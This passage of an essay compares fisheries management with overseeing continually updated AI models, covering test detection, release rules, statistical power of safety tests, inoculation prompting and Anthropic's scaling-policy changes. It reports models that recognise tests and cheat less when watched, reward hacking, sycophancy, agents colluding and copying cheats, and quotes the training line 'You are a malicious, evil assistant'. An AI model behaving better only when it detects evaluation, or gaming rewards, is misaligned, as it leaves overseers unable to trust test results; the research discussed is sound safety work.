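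Evidence about models can go out of date even faster. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes how a new Anthropic model contradicted the blogger's finding about cheating four days after the blogger published it. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned policymakers that methods for monitoring models are advancing too slowly compared with the models themselves, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

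A learning model can change faster than a fishery, which makes lead time more important but also shortens experiments. Sainsbury needed about five years to learn anything useful from the North West Shelf, while a small fine-tuning experiment can finish in hours. The danger depends on how quickly the model changes compared with how quickly people can notice, agree and act.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't recall the copies. Publishing weights is therefore more like the arrival of the sea lamprey in the Great Lakes than a change in a managed stock.

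The new owners of released weights can also train the model further. AISI found that removing selected material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Developers can't undo a release by restoring their own checkpoint, so the ecological case for caution before an irreversible step applies in full.

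### Fishers read the management plan

Fish respond to fishing without knowing that a plan exists. Diaz Pauli and Sih (2017) point out in *Behavioural responses to human‐induced change* that fishing gear removes fish that behave in certain ways, and that physiology and life history change along with behaviour. Fishers respond more quickly than fish because they can read the rules.

Managers of Alaska's halibut fishery limited the total catch and closed the season when the fleet reached the limit, so each skipper gained by catching fish before the others did. Eventually the fleet landed its whole limit, about 43 million pounds, in a few days each year. The International Pacific Halibut Commission, which regulates the fishery, attributed the short seasons to more efficient gear and a growing fleet (IPHC 1993). According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish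 Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*, stricter rules only made the race worse. In 1995 managers gave individual fishers their own quotas, which removed most of the reason to race.

Fleets can also move. *An Integrated Approach Is Needed for Ecosystem Based Fisheries Management* describes a simulated fishery in southern Australia where total fishing effort fell by 24 to 28 percent under two management strategies. But deepwater trawlers switched to the continental shelf for part of the year, and tiger flathead lost whatever they had gained from the restrictions. In *Human behaviour*, Fulton, Smith and colleagues (2011) found that resource users commonly behave in ways the designers didn't intend, whichever policy instrument managers choose. They argued that fisheries science had paid too little attention to this uncertainty compared with uncertainty about the fish.

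Training selects a language model's habits, as fishing selects for early maturity, but unlike a fish, the model can read its instructions and work out what a situation is for, as fishers can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked. They don't show that it thinks about the question unprompted, or that it behaves differently as a result.

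Evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. A test can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is.

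Claude Fable 5.2, the new model that surprised peralice, behaved more like a skipper with an inspector on board. It cheated on a task in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor's rates were 57 and 53 percent. This result is tentative and covers one task. It may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

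Being able to look inside the model helps here. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple formula applied to internal activations could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. A discussion started by the forum writer Ivanov quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed a model's internal sense of being tested, something a fisheries inspector cannot do to a skipper. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects.

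But such readings don't yet measure the problem clearly. Anthropic reported that internal readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic said little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

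Developers can also make their tests more like real use. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI can use a method called Deployment Simulation to predict the model's behaviour from recent real conversations. Outsiders can't easily check the result because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the conversations are private and the most informative evidence often stays with the company that built the model. In fisheries, by contrast, government scientists usually assess the stock, and the industry often disputes their figures.

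### Is the comparison itself valid?

Steinhardt anticipated the objection that a network is unlike an ecosystem because its parts are not adaptive agents. A fish can change its behaviour to survive, but a single artificial neuron has no interest in surviving. Steinhardt replied that groups of neurons might form subnetworks that act to preserve themselves, as a compulsion can persist in a person who invents reasons for giving in to it. Steinhardt also argued that even a network without such subnetworks belongs to a larger system that does adapt, which includes users, other models and the internet.

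The evidence for the reply about the larger system is much better. Ratings from users helped make GPT-4o more flattering, and cheating spread among Vaid's agents even though their weights never changed. Researchers have found internal patterns that affect a model's character, such as the "toxic persona", but a pattern that training can strengthen does not necessarily resist change. The comparison with a fishery is therefore more convincing for a model together with its users and other agents than for a network training alone on fixed data.

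A reader of Steinhardt's essay called its main claim nearly circular. If people call a system complex partly because they find it hard to understand, it isn't informative to say that complex systems are hard to control. This objection is fair when people use "complex" loosely. It is weaker when the word refers to structure, such as feedback among many parts, and researchers measure controllability separately. But then the claim is often false. For example, the harvest model has amplifying feedback at every value of K, yet the stock has no fold when K is 5.

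Sensitivity can even make control easier. At a pressure of 2.6, a stock of 4.5 is heading for collapse, but adding 0.2 puts it above the boundary and it recovers. A manager who can measure accurately and act quickly can therefore prevent collapse with a small change. Few fisheries managers can do either, but model developers can at least act quickly.

The same reader objected that Steinhardt's examples mostly described single attempts at control. A city builds a road, traffic gets worse, and the example ends there. Real managers can try again and learn from each attempt. This is a good point. The reader added that GPT-4 had written several of the essay's arguments on request, which suggested that such models were fairly easy to control. But following one request is weak evidence about values that must last through many updates.

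Some evidence from AI companies supports it. OpenAI paused its internal use of a new model after a series of incidents and built tests from the failures. Improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely in real use. Cursor followed a similar pattern when it corrected Composer's reward.

Control theory also supports it under certain conditions. A controller's *regret* is how much worse it does in total than the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. If regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. *Online Control in Population Dynamics* (2024) gives a controller with near-optimal regret for a class of linear population models. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2024) extends the approach to agents that adapt to the manager.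 The method requires that the manager can always move the agents' behaviour a little in any direction.

Such guarantees have limits that matter for learning models. If the system's rules keep changing at a steady pace, no controller can guarantee that its average shortfall against some standard classes of policy will shrink to zero. A low average shortfall also doesn't rule out an irreversible early mistake, such as releasing a model's weights.

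Repetition helps only if the feedback is also accurate, and for northern cod it often wasn't. If a model behaves well mainly when it recognises a test, its developer could be misled in the same way many times a year.

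## How could the management of a continually learning model be organised?

A company that updates a model every week faces a similar decision to an authority that sets a fishing quota every year. Each has a new measurement, a rough idea of its error, and colleagues who want to go ahead. Fisheries have done best where everyone agreed on a harvest control rule beforehand. The equivalent for a model would be an *update rule*, which determines from the latest test results whether the company may release the next version, must hold it back, or must return to an older checkpoint. AI companies already take several of the steps such a rule would need, but none appears to have published a complete one.

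### From a harvest rule to an update rule

| Step | What AI companies already do | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on objectives and limits | Publish descriptions of how a model should behave | Numerical limits on drift, agreed with users and other outsiders |
| Test the rule in simulation | Test training methods on smaller models | Run whole update rules on small models with planted faults |
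| Fix the triggers | Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Fix the test result that halts or reverses an update |
| Release in stages | Try new versions on some users | Keep a long-term control group on an old version |
| Revise | Add tests after a failure | Revise on a schedule, against predictions written down beforehand |

The limits might require the model to give harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of test questions and to flatter users no more than a chosen reference version does. The people who set them would also have to agree on how many good updates they are willing to lose, because a strict rule will sometimes block one. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes good character, but a release manager can't use that description to decide what to do when a score moves by half a point.

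The simulation step is management strategy evaluation applied to training. The company would take a small model through a simulated year of weekly updates and plant faults in them. One run might include a batch of insecure code in week 20, another a reward that favours flattery slightly more each week, and a third a judge model that misses half the harmful answers. The company would test every candidate rule in every run and count the harmful weeks, the needless rollbacks and the improvements lost.

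Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an experiment that resembles part of this process, in which AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best method still improved safety in a separate audit of long conversations and when applied to a model 4.5 times as large. The experiment tested training methods, but a company also needs to know when to stop an update.

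Control runs show which part of an update caused a change. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that acquired preferences through character training, one about cheese and one in favour of America, and then underwent reinforcement learning. After a control run on harmless prompts, with no reward opposing either preference, the cheese preference remained at 90.0 to 99.7 percent, while the pro-America preference ended at 18.8 to 89.0 percent. Harmful actions rose only when the reward opposed the earlier training. Without the control, a developer would probably have blamed the opposing reward for both the change in the pro-America preference and the rise in harmful actions.

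A random few percent of live users would stay on the old version as the control group, just as Paul Lake was left undisturbed for comparison with Peter Lake. Cursor already compares versions of Composer this way. However, a staged release can miss bad behaviour that benefits agents only once enough of them join in, as in the collusion game. A trial on 5 percent of agents could stay well below the tipping point and look safe, and the full release could still push the group past it.

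### A weekly test in numbers

Suppose the current model gives harmful answers to 0.5 percent of test questions, and the company wants to notice if an update raises this to 1 percent. The usual formula for the number of questions is

n = [ z₁ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is 0.005, p₁ is 0.01, and z₁ is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent or 2.576 for a rate of 0.5 percent. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent *power*, meaning that the test detects four in five real rises. The last column assumes that one update in 50 doubles the harmful rate.

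| False-alarm rate per test | Questions a week | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1,600 | 2.6 a year | 25% |
| 0.5% | about 2,800 | one in about four years | 77% |

The stricter test seems better, even though it takes 1,200 more questions a week, because staff who have seen three false alarms for every real one will soon start finding reasons to dismiss alarms.

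The formula slightly underestimates the number of questions needed, because it treats the count of harmful answers as continuous. With 2,800 questions, 80 percent power requires an alarm at 24 harmful answers, and a model that hasn't changed will reach 24 about once in two years. Holding the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent takes about 3,250 questions, with the alarm at 28.

The calculation's other assumptions matter more. It treats the 0.5 percent baseline as known exactly. If the company estimates it from a single test of the old version, it needs about 3,700 questions for each version, even at the 5 percent false-alarm rate. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of five close variants whose results have a correlation of 0.5, 1,600 questions provide about as much information as 530 independent ones. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5 percent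 of harmless answers raises the requirement from 1,600 to about 2,800. A company that runs ten such tests every week at the 5 percent rate will get at least one false alarm in 40 percent of weeks.

No number of questions helps if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it.

The reference point also matters. Suppose the harmful rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a week. If each version is compared with the one before, a test of 2,800 questions would find about half an extra harmful answer on average, too few to distinguish from noise. If the same test uses a fixed baseline, it has an even chance of raising an alarm by about the ninth week, when the rate has reached nearly 0.7 percent. Comparing only with last week creates the problem that fisheries scientists call a shifting baseline, but over a shorter time.

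After an alarm, the rule might be to hold the update and roll back only if a second test on fresh questions also raises an alarm. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate, this cuts false rollbacks to about one every eight years, but it catches only 64 percent of real rises instead of 80. A rollback also needs a change to the data or the reward if it is to last.

### Indicators that nobody trains on

A score becomes less informative once a company trains on it. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites several studies in which a proxy reward diverged from the true one as training optimised the proxy, with a wider gap for more capable models. Reward models also tend to score long or heavily formatted answers higher, so training can raise the score by making answers longer and adding bullet points.

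*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) proves a sharper version of this point in a simple model. At each step, an agent creates several variants of its behaviour, and an evaluator with a mistaken target scores them. Measured against that target, the agent improves exactly as fast as it would with a correct evaluator. Generating more variants only makes it reach the mistaken target sooner. The evaluator's scores don't reveal the mistake, just as thumbs-up ratings didn't reveal the problem with GPT-4o's flattery.

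Choosing between checkpoints has a similar effect even if the score is never used in training. Imagine ten checkpoints that all give harmful answers 0.5 percent of the time. On 1,600 questions, each should produce about eight harmful answers, but the best of the ten will typically produce about four by luck. A company that reports the best checkpoint's score will then report about half the true rate. If some checkpoints do well because they have become better at spotting tests, picking the top score also selects for that ability.

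So the company needs at least two sets of questions. It can use one for training and choosing checkpoints, and keep the other for deciding whether to release the model. It can still train the model to correct a known fault by collecting new examples of that fault, and then test the result on questions that weren't used in training.

Even a held-out test becomes less reliable with repeated use. A version that has doubled its harmful rate will pass one time in five. If the company retries with only cosmetic changes, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 67 percent. The rule should therefore count attempts, and an outside group could keep the questions and return only a pass or a fail.

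### Why keep more than one version?

The case for keeping models varied rests mostly on arithmetic and a few indirect results. Suppose a company uses one model to review another's updates, and the reviewer misses 10 percent of the bad ones. Two such reviewers with unrelated weaknesses would both miss only 1 percent. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared fault, perhaps because both were built from the same base model, they would both miss about 5.3 percent, so the second reviewer would add much less.

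Vaid's experiments give some support for this, because some models copied an accepted cheat while another model reported the faulty test. A mixed team would presumably have included a model that reported the problem, at least on that task.

An argument from selection also suggests that a company should keep some variety in its model's answers, because later corrections depend on it, as the recovery of fish stocks depends on genetic variation. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats alignment as an evolutionary process in which selection acts on the weights an agent gives to several objectives. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* bases its forecasts on a covariance formula that evolutionary biologists also use. Roughly, a small change in the reward shifts the average of a trait in proportion to how much the two vary together across the model's current answers.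 If every answer flatters the user equally, that covariance is zero, and a new penalty for flattery has nothing to select.

Keeping several versions in use requires more testing, since each needs its own 2,800 questions a week, and rarely used versions will get less scrutiny. A modest compromise would be to keep one older version in use as a control and a fallback, and to use reviewers from a different family of models.

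### Shaping values during training

A rule like this only catches bad updates. Two methods aim to make them rarer by supplying an unwanted trait from outside during training and removing it afterwards.

*Preventative steering* uses the persona vectors described earlier. While the model trains on new data, the developer adds a multiple of the vector for, say, flattery to its activations:

h′ = h + α · v

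*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the model then doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. As a simplified example, suppose the data would move the model 3 units towards flattery. If the developer adds those 3 units, the model already fits the flattering examples and its weights can stay where they are. The developer removes the addition before release. Adding 5 units would make training push the weights 2 units the other way, and the released model would be blunter than the original. In the tests described earlier, though, steering only partly suppressed the trait and also affected refusals.

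*Inoculation prompting* serves the same purpose but uses a written instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They propose that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general habits less.

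They then tried it on emergent misalignment. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking, or eccentric tastes in art and music. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the fault had no such effect. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so the one trained on insecure code kept writing it. This is useful when the developer wants the narrow behaviour, but not when that behaviour is itself a problem, as insecure code is.

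In another paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on cheating in code, misleading cues in restaurant reviews, sycophancy in maths and abusive replies on Reddit. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all of them. With two of the four instructions tried, a small Qwen model trained only on cheating solutions wrote correct programs more often than before training, probably because it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions.

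The method is sensitive to wording. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked far better against sycophancy than "respond as if". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the fault before training. How strongly an instruction did this predicted its success moderately to strongly in four of five cases. Such instructions are harder to find for models that already refuse harmful requests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its instructions often failed to bring out the fault, and that asking for a "villainous and wicked advisor" was more effective.

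Safety researchers worry more that the fault may remain in the model, where an instruction can bring it out. Tan and colleagues found that "You write insecure code" could still trigger broad misalignment in an inoculated model, although that sentence had never appeared in its training. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, also report that unwanted traits can appear under unrelated prompts and that models learn the wanted behaviour less well. Their remedy needs clean examples amounting to 5 percent of the data. They pair these with varied ordinary prompts instead of the inoculating instruction, and repeat them until the examples make up a quarter of the training.

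Across six combinations of model and trait, inoculating only the faulty examples reduced leakage and preserved more of the wanted behaviour than inoculating everything. Leaving faulty examples in the clean set increased leakage substantially, but inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is unsure. The trained models still showed the fault when someone asked for it.

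In another variant, the developer replaces the English instruction with an invented token. The developer trains the token to stand for the fault, uses it as the label during training, and deletes it from the model before release so that users can't type it (*Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, 2026). The paper also reports that Anthropic has used inoculation for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied a learned token earlier, between pretraining and fine-tuning. After one such model was later trained on risky advice, its rate of misaligned answers was 0.21 in the subject of that training and 0.17 in other subjects, compared with 0.49 and 0.41 without inoculation. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better in the trained subject and about as well in others.

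The main limitation of inoculation for a model that learns every week is that somebody has to name the fault in advance. Cursor couldn't have inoculated Composer against making invalid tool calls before noticing that the model benefited from them. The held-out tests should also include prompts that resemble the inoculating instruction, because an inoculated model looks best on the standard questions.

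### How hard to correct

The example of 3 units and 5 units raises the question of dose. Suppose users' ratings push a model's flattery score up by δ points between updates. The company measures the excess over its target with a random error e, of typical size σ, and corrects a share k of what it measures:

d(t+1) = d(t) + δ − k · (d(t) + e(t))

Here d is the true excess. In the long run, d averages δ/k, and measurement errors add a variance of kσ²/(2 − k). A weak correction (small k) therefore leaves a large steady excess, while a strong one shifts the model in response to measurement errors. When σ is 2 points, the typical distance from the target is as follows:

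| Share of the measured excess corrected | Drift of 1 point a week | Drift of 4 points a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 8.1 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 130% | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 190% | 8.7 | 9.0 |

Over-correction helps here only when the weekly drift is larger than the measurement error. If the company corrects by 200 percent or more of the measured deviation, the swings never settle. That limit drops to 100 percent if each correction takes an extra week to show up in the tests, so a company that sees no immediate effect should not correct harder. All of this assumes that the company can't remove the cause of the drift. If it can, changing the ratings' weight in the reward is better than correcting for their effect every week.

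### Do rules agreed in advance survive pressure?

An update rule is useful only if the company follows it even when doing so is expensive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a test case. It concerned dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, rather than drift in values, but it likewise set thresholds that triggered an agreed response. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes that response as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks.

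On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

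Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because that would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. They also point out that the commitment always had exceptions. The first version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

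Anthropic replaced the pause with promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, to have the reports reviewed externally in some circumstances, and to publish a list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. It kept its existing safeguards, then revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely saw a broken promise, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth much. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first. They feared that a published report admitting to unacceptable risk would never cause as much of a stir as a pause, that other companies would weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They eventually judged it better to be honest about constraints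 than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't honour.

That seems right about this pledge, but it also confirms the critics' point that a company can rewrite its own rule as the threshold approaches. Canada's new limit for northern cod raised a similar doubt, even though the science behind it may be sound. The episode suggests that a weekly update rule should be triggered by a count that outsiders can check, such as 28 harmful answers in 3,250, rather than by a judgement about whether a model has become dangerous. It also suggests that the response should be cheap. Going back to last week's version costs a company far less than halting its next model while rivals continue, so companies might well keep to a rollback rule even though the pledge to pause did not hold.

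By the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for slower progress in capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race was dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. In November, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) published a joint statement saying that Anthropic warns about AI improving itself, "yet races to build it first".

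*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with principles for a law. They include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the proposed law would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

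A fixed wait avoids the problem that undid the earlier pledge, because nobody has to decide whether a model has crossed an ambiguous line. It also gives evaluators time to find a fault before it can pass into the next generation. But a wait changes nothing if nobody has to act on their findings, and two weeks is short for anything like the laboratory trial. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He says of the belief that AI can be built safely that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but without naming a test result that would show the belief to be wrong.

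Caution may hurt companies less than they fear. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Competition is the stronger reason to put the wait into law, because a law would also bind rivals, much as the harvest rule for southern bluefin tuna covers several countries. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait on its own and can drop it without anyone else's agreement, as it did with its pledge to pause.
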